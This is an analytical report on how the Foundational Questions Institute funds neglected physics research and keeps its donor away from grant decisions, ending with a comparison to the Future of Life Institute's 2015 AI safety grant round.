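# FQXi as a model for independent institutes that fund neglected foundational questions

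## What FQXi is and how it separates donors from grant decisions

The Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) is a small American organization that funds research on the foundations of physics and cosmology, on questions such as what time is, how to make sense of quantum mechanics, and whether ours is the only universe. The cosmologists Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, set it up with money from the John Templeton Foundation, a charity that promotes dialogue between science and religion. FQXi's *How We Make a Difference* reports that the institute has since given out more than $29 million through ten calls for large grants and 28 rounds of small ones.

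Sources differ on when FQXi was founded. Tegmark launched the institute in October 2005 at a Templeton symposium in Berkeley for the 90th birthday of the physicist Charles Townes, as Schwarzschild reported in *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005). The legal entity and the first call for proposals followed in February 2006. A profile of Aguirre in UC Santa Cruz Magazine (2019) gives the founding year as 2005, while FQXi's *About Us* gives 2006.

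Schwarzschild put Templeton's funding at about $6 million in grants over four years. Inside Higher Ed's *Separation of Church and Science* gave the founding gift as $6.2 million, from a foundation then worth $1.1 billion. The first awards, in July 2006, gave $2.2 million to 30 physicists at Harvard, Yale, Stanford and elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Templeton Foundation awards grants for speculative physics* (2006). Templeton was then the only donor, so Tegmark and Aguirre had to persuade other physicists that the research needed private money and that Templeton would not choose which research to fund.

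### The argument that agencies leave a gap

Aguirre made the case for FQXi in March 2006, in a guest post on Cosmic Variance, a blog run by physicists. He argued that some questions about the deep nature of reality matter a great deal, both to physicists and to people at large. In his view, government agencies avoid work that is speculative, risky or "too philosophical", and prefer fairly proven methods that will probably advance science along known routes. Good research on the deep questions goes undone as a result, and a private donor can pay for it. Aguirre thought the agencies' caution produced a lot of excellent science, and he wanted FQXi to complement them, so its rule is to fund the kinds of work that agencies would not, rather than ordinary work they lack the money for.

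Aguirre disagreed with the objection that agencies would fund such research if it were worth doing, and said that Einstein, Bohr, Schrödinger and Pauli would probably have disagreed too. He added that Templeton had given the money expressly for foundational questions, so FQXi was not taking it from conventional physics. The appeal to Einstein is weak evidence. It shows that philosophical thinking has helped physics before, but not that agencies in 2006 were turning down good proposals. The point about the money is stronger, because if the agencies were right, the main loss was Templeton's own funds, along with some of the researchers' time.

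A graduate student raised a different problem in the comments under the post, the scarcity of job security. The student wrote that plenty of professors turn to speculative topics once they have tenure, but no amount of money would persuade a junior researcher to do so earlier. Aguirre answered that having a grant would help a tenure case, as would seeing senior people work openly on such questions. FQXi still takes the worry seriously. According to its *FAQs*, it normally supports only part-time work, between 15% and 40%, alongside a scientist's usual research. That limits the damage to a career but doesn't remove the fear. To the extent the student was right, money alone will mostly reach people whose jobs are already secure.

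### Who decides

The separation between donor and grants, as Aguirre described it in 2006, works in this order:

1. The donor accepts a charter that defines the research FQXi exists to support. Templeton's only condition was that FQXi's grant-making stay consistent with it.
2. FQXi writes the request for proposals and appoints the expert panel that reviews the applications.
3. The review panel and a standing Scientific Advisory Panel give their advice.
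4. The two scientific directors, Tegmark and Aguirre, make the decision. The corporate bylaws gave them this power, so it did not rest on an informal understanding with the donor.
5. The same people decide whether a grant continues. Templeton had no say over renewals either.

Under these rules Templeton could not pick a grantee, veto one or cut one off halfway. (The governance has since grown. FQXi's *Our Team* lists a board of directors, with Aguirre as its president, and a Scientific Advisory Council.)

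The physicist Sean Carroll, who wrote for the blog and had turned down Templeton money himself, asked whether he would be eligible for a grant to turn his defence of atheistic materialism into a book or television series. Aguirre said that the panel would judge the application on its merits, like any other. If Templeton was displeased, the question would be whether the grant broke the charter, and the panel would already have tacitly decided that it did not by funding it. If Templeton still disagreed, Aguirre said, "that is a situation we would have to deal with."

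Aguirre's candid answer shows the limits of the protection. He mentioned no third party who could settle a dispute over the charter's meaning, and a donor who lost the dispute could decline to give again. Templeton had promised nothing beyond the first four years. *Zenith Grants*, FQXi's public list of its large grants, includes nothing like Carroll's hypothetical project. It does list awards to Carroll of about $60,000 in 2015 and again in 2018. His public opposition to Templeton's aims evidently did not bar him from funding, but both projects were ordinary theoretical physics and would not have bothered the donor.

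Aguirre acknowledged that the charter also incorporated Templeton's own reason for giving, namely that foundational research bears on philosophy, theology and religious belief. But when the first awards came out, Carroll, in *Foundational Questioners Announced*, quoted FQXi's flat "No" to the question of whether reconciling science and religion was part of its mission, and he found nothing in the awards about looking for God through physics. He still had an "extremely mild" worry that publicity for FQXi would serve Templeton's larger purpose. Another physicist had noticed that Templeton's website displayed FQXi among its own projects, next to ones on "spirituality" and "unlimited love". A charter clause could do little to prevent this, and Aguirre didn't want one. He wrote that if the gift reflected well on Templeton, Templeton deserved it.

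### The donor-advised fund

FQXi chooses its grantees, but the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity, handles much of the work of paying them. FQXi has a donor-advised fund there, which is an account from which the charity legally makes payments on FQXi's advice. FQXi's scientists select a project and recommend it. The foundation then checks that the recipient may lawfully receive the money, sends it and handles the financial reporting. FQXi also makes some grants directly.

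The arrangement suits an institute with few staff and no office. FQXi calls itself a "virtual institute" and says it would rather spend on programmes than on premises. But about half of its grants have gone to institutions outside the United States, and American law makes such grants laborious. As a private operating foundation, FQXi gives grants only to nonprofit organisations or their equivalents, so someone has to establish that each foreign university qualifies. Paying a for-profit company would require a further reporting procedure that FQXi considers too costly. A community foundation can spread the cost of this work over many such payments, which FQXi cannot do because it runs a large round only every year or two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a newer "virtual fund" that helps donors decide where to give, keeps an account at the same foundation.

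As a side effect, researchers without a university post must find a nonprofit to receive the money for them. The physicist Garrett Lisi took his 2006 grant through Fractured Atlas, an organisation that mainly serves artists.

A donor-advised fund adds legal and financial checks between the donor and the grantee. It doesn't limit a donor's influence on the science, because the community foundation acts on whatever FQXi recommends.

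### Woit's criticism

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a persistent critic of string theory, thought Templeton had no need to steer FQXi's grants because, by funding FQXi, it had already backed two of the scientists most interested in the multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of many, perhaps with different physical laws in each. He was responding, in *FQXI and Templeton News*, to FQXi's second round of grants in 2008, which included several on the multiverse. He did not claim that Templeton was telling anyone what to study, but he took its choice of scientists to reflect its own view of science.

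There is decent evidence for his premise. The Templeton Foundation held a symposium on this subject at Stanford in 2005, and the programme, *Multiverse and String Theory* (2005), lists Tegmark among the sixteen researchers. At least four of the others won FQXi grants in the first two rounds: Paul Davies, Andrei Linde, Eva Silverstein and Alexander Vilenkin. The symposium was part of an initiative to discover "new spiritual information" through good science. UC Santa Cruz Magazine says the founders acted because the multiverse and related ideas needed help gaining acceptance. However, the symposium's organisers also asked whether the multiverse theory is falsifiable and whether it can survive Occam's razor, which suggests they did not intend the event simply to promote it.

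Aguirre replied in the comments that Templeton was "very hands-off" and had given no guarantee of future money. He wrote that the multiverse applicants had out-competed others because most of the top people in the field applied and wrote good proposals, whereas the number of well-written proposals against the multiverse was "small or negligible". The panel, he said, would have welcomed more of them. FQXi had funded 33 of roughly 190 initial proposals, so many other applicants were also rejected. Urs Schreiber, who had agreed to serve on that year's review panel, also wrote that Templeton had no influence on the scientific decisions.

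Of the 63 grants on FQXi's list for 2006 and 2008, six have "multiverse" or "landscape" in the title (the landscape is string theorists' name for the range of universes their theory allows). These six total about $496,000, or a tenth of the $4.9 million awarded. Counting titles is crude, and Woit would have added at least one more grant, Raphael Bousso's. Still, a tenth seems consistent with Woit's description of the multiverse as "one of the main topics", and it is far too little to make FQXi mainly a funder of multiverse research.

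Aguirre's reply is credible, but it concerns the choice among applications, while Woit was talking about what happened before any arrived, so both can be right. Researchers decide whether to apply partly by looking at who runs an institute and at its stated aims. FQXi's examples of suitable projects for the first round included methods for computing probabilities in a string-theory multiverse. A cosmologist who thought the multiverse was a mistake could reasonably have concluded that the call was meant for others. Aguirre regretted that some scientists he admired had not applied, but FQXi did not approach individuals because he wanted to be even-handed and push no agenda. That policy probably had the opposite effect, since it left the pool of applicants to form around the founders' known interests. An institute with the same worry could invite sceptics to apply and still judge every proposal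 without considering the donor's wishes.

### Grants for a named theme

FQXi's 2006 and 2008 grant rounds were open to any foundational question in physics and cosmology. From 2010, its large rounds had themes, including the nature of time, the physics of information, the physics of the observer and, in 2020, consciousness. A donor can influence the choice of theme much more directly than the choice of grantees.

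The physics of information is the clearest case, because the Templeton Foundation has published a description of the grant that specifies the topic. According to the description, existing studies of information in physics concentrate on applications and fundamental theory and neglect the foundational questions. FQXi coordinates the call, outreach, review and selection, and its donor-advised fund does the checking and paying. The description is worded as a proposal from FQXi ("our proposed Large and Mini Grants"), so Templeton does not appear to have dictated the subject, though it did have to approve it. In practice, the donor approves or rejects a field of inquiry, and the institute then picks the projects within it.

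That round, in 2013, produced 37 grants worth about $3 million. The projects ranged from black holes to the information capacity of the brain, and none had the multiverse in its title. Bousso, who had won a grant in 2010 for "The Future of the Multiverse", now won one for "Information in Free Fall". Other project titles also followed the themes. Samir Mathur of Ohio State University received a grant for "What is an event?" in 2015, when the theme was "The Physics of What Happens", and another for "What is an observer?" in 2016, when the theme was the observer. Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism, an account of how the everyday world emerges from quantum physics, appeared in the title of a 2008 grant, then alongside information in 2013 and alongside agents in 2018. It's hard to tell from titles whether the themes changed the research or mostly changed how applicants described it.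 If they mostly changed the descriptions, choosing a theme gives a donor less control than it seems to.

In *Ways to Give*, FQXi openly invites donors to pay for themed rounds connected to its mission, and even for rounds that only certain groups of applicants may enter. This doesn't break the charter, which keeps donors away from individual applications and from renewals. Donors can still choose which founders to back, accept or refuse a theme, and stop giving. The last two freedoms reinforce each other, because FQXi runs large rounds only when it can raise the money for them, and a theme that no donor likes will not get a round, however good the proposals might have been. Ian Durham, a physicist writing on the institute's own site, came close to saying so in *Science Funding and the Future of FQxI* (2024), where he complained of science funding that caters to "the whims and interests of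 private funders" and conceded that FQXi itself depends on outside money.

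## How FQXi selects research that agencies avoid

Once a donor has accepted a theme, FQXi writes a request for proposals, a public call that explains what it will pay for and how it will judge applications. The theme leaves applicants some room. Writing for FQXi in *(Guest Post) FQXi*, Brendan Foster (2010) announced that year's round with a focus on "Time and Foundations", but said FQXi would also consider more general proposals "of exceptional quality". The 2013 request, reprinted in Mladiinfo's *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information*, invited work from biophysics, complexity theory and computer science as well as from physics and cosmology. Durham traces this widening to FQXi's 2011 conference on time, where the topics included memory and life.

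### Topical, foundational and unconventional

Applicants have to show that their project is topical, foundational and unconventional. "Topical" means that it fits the theme. "Foundational" means that it could have significant and broad implications for our understanding of the "ultimate" nature of reality. For example, FQXi counts research on the nature of time as foundational, but not research on making timers smaller.

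When FQXi launched, a physicist commenting on Aguirre's 2006 post asked whether it would have funded Kenneth Wilson, whose years of technical calculation on the renormalization group changed how physicists think about their theories. Aguirre replied that FQXi would be much less interested in a purely technical advance than in one that changed how people view the physics, and that high risk was a plus but not enough by itself. He thought FQXi would have been pleased to fund Wilson, but that a panel might have struggled to foresee that the work would be more than technical. He called this "the real challenge" in deciding what to fund.

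FQXi uses the criterion "unconventional" to select research that agencies avoid. The research must be rigorous, but it should fill "a gap, not a shortfall", in the words of the 2013 request. A good candidate for an FQXi grant will generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the Department of Energy (DOE), the main American funders of physics, and vice versa. So a solid mainstream proposal that narrowly missed an NSF grant should fail at FQXi too.

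What counts as unconventional changes over time. In 2006, one commenter was "a bit disturbed" to find the arrow of time and multiverse probabilities among FQXi's examples of unconventional research, because nearly everyone would call them mainstream. Aguirre partly agreed, replying that the topics had been very unconventional a few years earlier and that the panel might decide to fund things "less staid and dull than the multiverse". FQXi now says it reassesses what counts as unconventional at the start of each round. If it applies this rule strictly, it should stop funding a topic once the topic becomes respectable, even if its own grants helped make it so.

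### From a 500-word summary to a grant

The first stage requires only a short proposal. In 2013 this was a 300 to 500 word summary, a draft budget of up to 200 words and a CV, due in mid-January. A panel appointed by FQXi screened these and, around the start of March, invited some applicants to submit a full proposal by the end of April. The full proposal included a research plan of up to 15 pages, a detailed budget, the names of three recommended referees and a list of all the senior researchers' present and pending funding. More reviewers then judged the full proposals on the same criteria, and grants began in September.

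Reviewers rate proposals by expected scientific impact per dollar. Among other things, FQXi asks them to look for a high product of the likelihood of success and the importance of the result. This amounts roughly to ranking projects by *pV/C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of succeeding and *C* the cost. Long shots can therefore compete with safe projects. A project with a one-in-ten chance of a result worth 100 units scores the same as an equally expensive one that is certain to yield 10. Either can double its score by halving its budget, so applicants have a reason to ask for less. Nobody can measure *p* or *V* beforehand, so the ranking still depends on the reviewers' judgement.

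In 2008, FQXi awarded 33 grants from about 190 initial proposals. The grants on its list total $2.68 million and range from $15,166 to $170,000, with an average of about $81,000. Many winners got less than they had asked for, as Aguirre noted in his comments under Woit's post. About 17% of applicants succeeded, which is no better than the usual rate at the NSF, which Aguirre put at 10% to 20%.

In 2019 FQXi concentrated about $7 million, roughly a quarter of everything it has given in large grants, on six projects under the theme "Information As Fuel", mostly for laboratory experiments. Durham, writing in 2024, treated the choice between many modest grants and a few large ones as an open question for the institute. He also warned that seed grants work only if someone else will continue to support the research. This is a particular problem for FQXi, because agencies that avoid a project for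 its subject may well keep avoiding it after the first grant runs out.

Winners of multi-year grants must apply for renewal each year, and every grantee files a final report. Aguirre said that FQXi checks that grantees are doing "something like what they said they would" and making progress before it renews their funding. This is a sensible precaution, but it conflicts slightly with funding high-risk research, where a good project may have nothing to show after a year.

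### Overhead, part-time work and non-profit status

FQXi caps overhead, the money a university takes from a grant for its general costs, at 15% of the direct costs of the research. A $100,000 grant therefore leaves at least about $87,000 for the project, compared with about $67,000 at a rate of 50%. The university has to cover the rest of its general costs from other sources. FQXi doesn't explain the cap, but the reason is probably its emphasis on impact per dollar. With grants this small, a high rate would use up money that could have paid for a workshop or several months of someone's time.

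To protect careers, FQXi normally limits its support to 15% to 40% of a scientist's time. A commenter on Aguirre's 2006 post thought this would do little good, because if a junior researcher spent up to 40% of their effort on an FQXi project that failed, the lost publications could end their career. Aguirre admitted that FQXi couldn't remove all the risk, and pointed out that paying someone's full salary for years wouldn't help them either if the research failed.

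FQXi seems to apply the rule flexibly. It says it prefers part-time support to full-time appointments, but Aguirre noted that some of the 2008 grants to famous scientists paid for postdoctoral positions. The rule also suits people who already have a salary, since 15% of a salary is not enough to live on.

Only a non-profit body can receive the money, and independent researchers have met this rule in various ways. FQXi lists Julian Barbour's grants, $99,563 in 2008 and $123,280 in 2010, under Oxford University. A commenter on Woit's post, evidently the other Oxford winner, Bob Coecke, said that Barbour had always paid for his own research and that Oxford's philosophers of physics gave him an affiliation so that he could use the library. Garrett Lisi took his second grant, in 2008, through an organisation called Theiss Research, as did Michael Reisenberger. FQXi advises others to look for a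 university that will grant them visiting rights or a non-profit that will oversee the money. Researchers whom physicists already know can manage this, but it is much harder for others.

### Whether the winners needed FQXi

Woit's sharpest question about the 2008 round was how multiverse research could count as unconventional under the gap rule when its supporters often claimed that theirs was becoming the dominant view. Three of the grantees, Andrei Linde, Alexander Vilenkin and Raphael Bousso, were among the most prominent people in their fields, worked at major institutions and regularly appeared in the press. Woit was also puzzled by the grant to Subir Sachdev, a Harvard professor who proposed to apply methods from string theory to condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. Woit considered this one of the most fashionable topics in string theory, though he allowed that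 it might look unconventional to condensed matter physicists. The four grants totaled about $368,000, or 14% of the round, and Linde's was the second largest in the round.

Aguirre replied that well-known scientists at top institutions are often well paid but not always well funded, and that "you'd be surprised" in some cases. This is plausible but only partly answers Woit. A famous physicist's lack of grant money is a shortfall, which FQXi's rule excludes. To show a gap, Aguirre needed to say that agencies were rejecting these people because of what they wanted to study. Another commenter offered a little evidence of that kind. One famous journal had rejected his multiverse paper as too speculative before an equally famous one published it. He suspected that acceptance depended heavily on the author's name, in which case Linde would have needed FQXi less than most.

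Carroll had raised a similar doubt about the first round. He liked the list, but he could see almost all of the 2006 proposals getting money from the NSF, the DOE or NASA, "although perhaps it might have been more difficult". His remark was a quick impression rather than a study. If he was right, more of the work would have happened without the grants than FQXi's rule implies.

Some grantees' accounts suggest otherwise. Matthew Leifer won $71,680 in 2006 for work on quantum probability. In *fqxi award announcements* (2006), he looked forward to doing foundational work "without having to pretend it has any practical applications in quantum information". Coecke wrote that his 2008 grant let him work on the foundations of physics from a computer science department, and hire someone who would otherwise have struggled to find a postdoctoral job. Both were glad of the money, so they aren't neutral,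 but they describe a benefit that Carroll's test misses. An agency might well have funded Leifer but steered him towards a different problem.

Reviewers can see from the full proposal's list of present and pending funding whether an applicant already has money, but not whether an agency would have funded the project. FQXi could judge that better by asking applicants to include any rejections from agencies, with the agency reviewers' comments.

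### Whether ordinary peer review can find unusual work

FQXi changed the criteria and chose its own panel, but otherwise kept the confidential expert review that the big agencies use. This makes its decisions easier to defend to other physicists, but it also means FQXi relies on established experts to recognise ideas that such experts tend to dislike.

Research by Chris Riedl and colleagues, summarised in the Network Science Institute's *Highly novel research proposals being systematically rejected*, suggests that evaluators systematically turn down highly novel proposals because the ideas fall outside their own ways of understanding a subject. FQXi's instructions should offset some of this, since its reviewers know to look for unconventional work, but they don't help reviewers judge an idea they can't follow.

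In 2006, a commenter asked how a panel could assess someone who rejected the basic assumptions of modern physics and had no academic credentials. Aguirre answered that such a person might be doing something worthwhile but would be extraordinarily hard to tell apart from the many who were not. He wrote, "I don't really know of a solution to this". In practice, FQXi funds unusual ideas from people with recognisable training, and Aguirre seems to have accepted that limit from the start.

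The short first stage probably makes selection tighter. Chris Austin, a rejected applicant in 2008, wrote that his most concise summary ran to about 1,500 words. Cutting it to 500 removed most of the proposed work, and about half of what remained was there to show that the project was topical, foundational and unconventional. Aguirre replied that FQXi was considering the matter, because 500 words was "a real challenge for both proposers and reviewers". But Fetzer Franklin Fund's *Consciousness in the Physical World*, which announced a joint round with FQXi in 2020, still calls for 300 to 500 words that explicitly address all three tests.

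When applicants must explain the science in 250 words, reviewers are likely to rely on the CV, which favors people whose work they already know. Another 2008 commenter complained of having heard of all but three of the winners. Either a small field or this kind of screening could explain that. FQXi could easily reduce the problem by moving the eligibility statement outside the word limit.

Other funders have changed how they review proposals. Grand Challenges, a global-health grants programme, hides applicants' identities from an "Innovation Panel" and lets any one member mark a proposal for funding. A proposal that one reviewer loves and the others find baffling can therefore be funded, whereas a panel that averages its scores will tend to drop it. One person's bad judgement can also get a project funded.

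### The lottery for small grants

For its smallest awards, FQXi gave up ranking altogether. FQXi's *Fulcrum Grants* describes a programme of $1,000 to $15,000 for travel, workshops, lectures and other small projects, open only to the institute's members. Staff confirm that each applicant is a member, has followed the guidelines and has no significant flaw in the project. The remaining applications go into what FQXi calls a "quantum lottery", where the chance of success is proportional to

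1 / (*C* + *P*/2)

where *C* is the amount the applicant is requesting now and *P* is the total of their past Fulcrum wins. Suppose three members apply:

| Applicant | Request (*C*) | Past wins (*P*) | *C* + *P*/2 | Chance on first draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, small request | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | 60% |
| Newcomer, large request | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | 20% |
| Past winner, small request | $5,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | 20% |

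FQXi keeps drawing names until the requests exceed the budget, then pays applicants in the order drawn. If the last request would go only slightly over, FQXi may pay it anyway. Otherwise it carries the leftover money into the next round.

The formula gives newcomers little reason to inflate their requests. On the first draw, a newcomer who asks for $5,000 has a 60% chance of winning and one who asks for $15,000 has a 20% chance, so both can expect $3,000 on average. Past winners can expect somewhat more if they ask for more. Their earlier grants lower their chance whatever they request, so a larger request reduces it proportionally less than it would for a newcomer.

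The lottery mainly saves reviewers' time, which could easily be worth more than a $1,000 travel grant. It also avoids the bias against novelty, because a strange project that passes the basic check has the same chance as a safe one of the same size from a member with the same record. For the same reason, it can't favour an excellent project over an adequate one.

The lottery also excludes outsiders. According to FQXi's *Membership Nomination*, members need a PhD and an exceptional record in research or outreach, and existing members nominate them. FQXi has just over 350 members. In effect, it judges people once, when they join, and then chooses projects by chance. This seems reasonable for a workshop or a plane ticket, but it would be much riskier for a grant of $100,000.

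### Evidence on results

FQXi's figures for its scientific output are rough. On a single page, it credits its grants with both "thousands" of scientific papers and "over 1,000". Even from an exact count, it would be hard to tell how much research the grants added, since most grantees were productive scientists who would have published something anyway. In FQXi's *Testimonials*, the physicist Joshua Deutsch says the institute's impact "vastly exceeds its size and resources", but the people quoted there are grantees, advisers and members.

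An independent evaluation could do better by comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. The 2008 round alone had more than 150 unsuccessful applicants. An evaluator could test the gap rule directly by checking how many of them carried out their projects with other funding. FQXi has the applications and final reports needed for this study.

FQXi says it partly funded a test of collapse theories, which try to explain why a measurement always finds a particle in just one state when quantum mechanics allows it to be in a combination of several. These theories add a random process to the standard equations, so weak that it hardly affects single particles but strong enough to give large objects definite positions. If the process is real, it should also make matter give off faint X-rays. Physicists looked for these X-rays in data from XENONnT, a liquid-xenon detector designed to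 search for dark matter, and published the results in Physical Review Letters in March 2026.

They found no sign of the radiation, so they could set stricter limits on collapse theories. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports limits a hundred times stricter than before on one leading theory and five times stricter on another, the Diósi–Penrose model. The experiment ruled out values in the range that the first theory's proposers had originally suggested. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026), a review from October, still ranks XENONnT's limit as the strongest direct one from radiation on the Diósi–Penrose model, though that limit applies only to versions in which the random process has no memory of its past.

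FQXi's connection to this research probably goes back about a decade. In 2015 it gave $85,000 to Catalina Curceanu, of Italy's national nuclear physics laboratory at Frascati, to test collapse models experimentally. In 2020 it gave $78,000 to a team that included her and Lajos Diósi, one of the two physicists the model is named after. She also won at least seven of the small grants between 2017 and 2021, totaling $20,600. The University of Zurich's *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with the XENONnT Dark Matter Detector* notes that scientists from Frascati then worked with the XENONnT team on the search.

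FQXi hopes for outcomes like this, in which modest grants help turn an argument about the meaning of quantum mechanics into a measurement. But the detector already existed for another purpose and Curceanu worked at a national laboratory, so some version of the test might have gone ahead without FQXi.

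## How the 2015 AI safety grants applied the same procedure

In 2014 Tegmark and Aguirre helped to found a second organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), to reduce the risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. The EA Forum lists Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark as the other founders. Aguirre told Filan (2025) that AI was then "just starting to work a little bit" and that human-level AI seemed decades away, which made it "pleasantly abstract" to think about. FLI began as a mainly academic group that also tried to get university researchers, companies and a few policymakers to talk to each other.

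### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015, according to its *January 2015 newsletter* (2015). That month it also published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

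Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, attended the conference. On 15 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced that he had given $10 million for a grants programme that FLI would run, with most of the money going to technical research (CSER, 2015). FLI's press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

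FQXi started with a donor and then had to win over sceptical physicists. FLI had less persuading to do because it already had prominent researchers' signatures when it received Musk's money. It set aside about $6 million for the first round and kept $4 million for later, half of which went to ten projects in 2018 (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

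### Two nearly identical calls

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued its request for proposals within weeks of the conference. *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) follows FQXi's 2013 call so closely that whole sentences differ by only a few words. The 2013 wording below comes from the Mladiinfo reprint.

| | FQXi, 2013 | FLI, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Research that "would otherwise go unperformed" | Speculative, non-mainstream or high-risk | Long-term, non-commercial, speculative or non-mainstream |
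| Relation to conventional funding | "a gap, not a shortfall" | "complement, not supplement" |
| A good candidate will generally not suit | NSF, DOE | NSF, DARPA (the US military's research agency), corporate research |
| Basis for rating | "expected scientific impact per dollar" | "expected positive impact per dollar" |
| Initial proposal | 300–500 words, short budget, CV | The same, with up to 1,000 words for centres |
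| Full proposal | Up to 15 pages, three referees | The same, with up to 20 pages for centres |

Both calls also list eight factors for reviewers to weigh, covering the same points in the same order. FLI replaced "scientific impact" with "positive impact" in the main criterion but kept FQXi's phrase "scientific return per dollar" further down. FLI also seems to have copied a section number by mistake. It wrote that reviewers would judge full proposals by the criteria in Section III, which is where FQXi had its criteria in 2013, but FLI's own criteria were in Section II.

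FQXi's versions are older. Aguirre used the phrase "would otherwise go unperformed" in March 2006, in *The Foundational Questions Institute (Anthony Aguirre)*, a guest post he and Carroll published. In 2010 Foster described FQXi's two-step application and its payment of grants through a donor-advised fund. FLI also paid its grants through such a fund, at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. According to the John Templeton Foundation, FQXi's fund for its 2013 theme was there too, so FQXi probably used this arrangement first.

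The overhead cap is weaker evidence. FLI limited overhead to 15%, and FQXi's *FAQs* give the same figure today, but the 2013 reprint doesn't mention overhead. Metanexus' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2005) set a 15% limit for a grants programme that carried Templeton's name, before FQXi had made any grants. Both institutes may have adopted a rule that Templeton's circle already used.

The matching texts and the two shared founders suggest that FLI used FQXi's call as its template, but no founder has said so. Aguirre didn't mention FQXi when he told Filan about the 2015 grants. Still, the stray reference to Section III is hard to explain unless someone at FLI was editing the older document.

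### What FLI changed

FLI dropped FQXi's "foundational" and "unconventional" tests and asked only that work be "topical" and "impactful". It kept the gap rule as part of the explanation of impact, so applicants no longer had to use some of their 500 words to argue that they were unconventional. Instead, FLI required that the research make AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time, including work on current problems whose solutions might be first steps towards such work.

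Few academics had worked on this before, so FLI published a research priorities document alongside the call to show what such work might look like. The call also gave examples from computer science, law, economics and education. The computer science examples included verification, which means proving that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted, and validity, which concerns whether a system that meets its formal requirements could still do something nobody wants. FLI expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on education and on law, ethics and economics, but said it would adjust these shares to the applications it received.

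FLI also advertised grants larger than FQXi's average award in 2008, with $100,000 to $500,000 for projects and $500,000 to $1.5 million for research centres on AI policy. It didn't adopt FQXi's preference for part-time work.

These changes fit a different aim. FQXi mostly served physicists who already wanted to study foundational questions and couldn't get paid for it. FLI wanted its funding to bring people and standing to a new research area, which is called field-building, so it had to attract academics who had never worked on AI safety. It told applicants they needed no earlier publications on the subject, because it wanted researchers to move into areas where they "may not have had opportunities before".

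The grants attracted some prominent AI researchers, including Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Manuela Veloso, one of its past presidents; and Francesca Rossi, who led the body behind the field's main international conference. Dietterich proposed to study how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not anticipated. Woit's complaint about famous grantees has less force here, because a well-known researcher working on safety could make the subject respectable to others, even if that researcher could already get other work funded.

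### The round and its totals

Initial proposals were due on 1 March 2015. On 30 March, *AI grant results* (Tegmark 2015) reported that FLI had received about 300, requesting about $100 million in total. By then, reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. A panel met in late June to decide the awards, and on 1 July *And the winners are…* (Tegmark 2015) announced 37 winning teams. Most projects were to start by September.

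About one applicant in eight succeeded, or about half of those who reached the second stage. By coincidence, FQXi's 2013 round also produced 37 grants, but from 211 initial applications, according to the University of Waterloo's *IQC researchers awarded FQXi grant* (2013). That is a success rate of nearly 18%. FQXi had allowed about six weeks to screen those applications, while FLI planned to screen its own in three.

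The largest award, £1 million, went to a joint centre run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015). Musk, the main donor, was an adviser to CSER. There is no sign that he influenced the award, but a procedure meant to keep donors away from grant decisions should deal openly with such ties.

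Sources put the round's total between $6.5 million and $7 million. FLI had planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money, and a second funder, Open Philanthropy, added $1,186,000, which would make $7,186,000 if FLI spent everything. In July 2015 FLI said it planned to award "about $7 million", but its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million, awarded to the same number of recipients. The lower figure may be what FLI eventually paid, since the July figure was a plan and FLI issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. The title of FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives a larger number, which evidently adds Open Philanthropy's contribution to all of Musk's $10 million.

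### Why a second donor stepped in

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had made AI risk a priority that March, followed the round from the start. It had two reasons to add money. Its staff thought after the first stage that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and a condition on Musk's gift required FLI to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years.

This condition caused trouble because applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support, usually in equal yearly amounts. If FLI had committed its full $2 million for the first year, with $500,000 of that going to one-year projects, only $1.5 million would have been due in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million of the $6 million unallocated. Open Philanthropy could fund the shorter projects. Its staff also asked some applicants to spread their budgets over more years, and many agreed.

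The even schedule favoured three-year projects over short ones of equal merit, although a donor could easily think of it as harmless bookkeeping and Musk had no apparent wish to influence the science. Templeton's charter condition didn't have this effect on FQXi.

FLI also let its second donor, Open Philanthropy, get much more involved in the decisions than FQXi's rules allowed Templeton to be. In a later review of the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had considered contributing mainly because it hoped to take part in the process. The review panel included one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed at the first stage without him. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy staff also attended the final panel meeting, where they focused on the proposals their money would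 affect.

The arrangement brought useful expertise to a new subject, and the donor's help with budgets probably rescued some value in about ten projects. But it gave up a protection in FQXi's bylaws, which kept the donor's adviser out of the room when applications were judged.

### Open Philanthropy's judgement of the round

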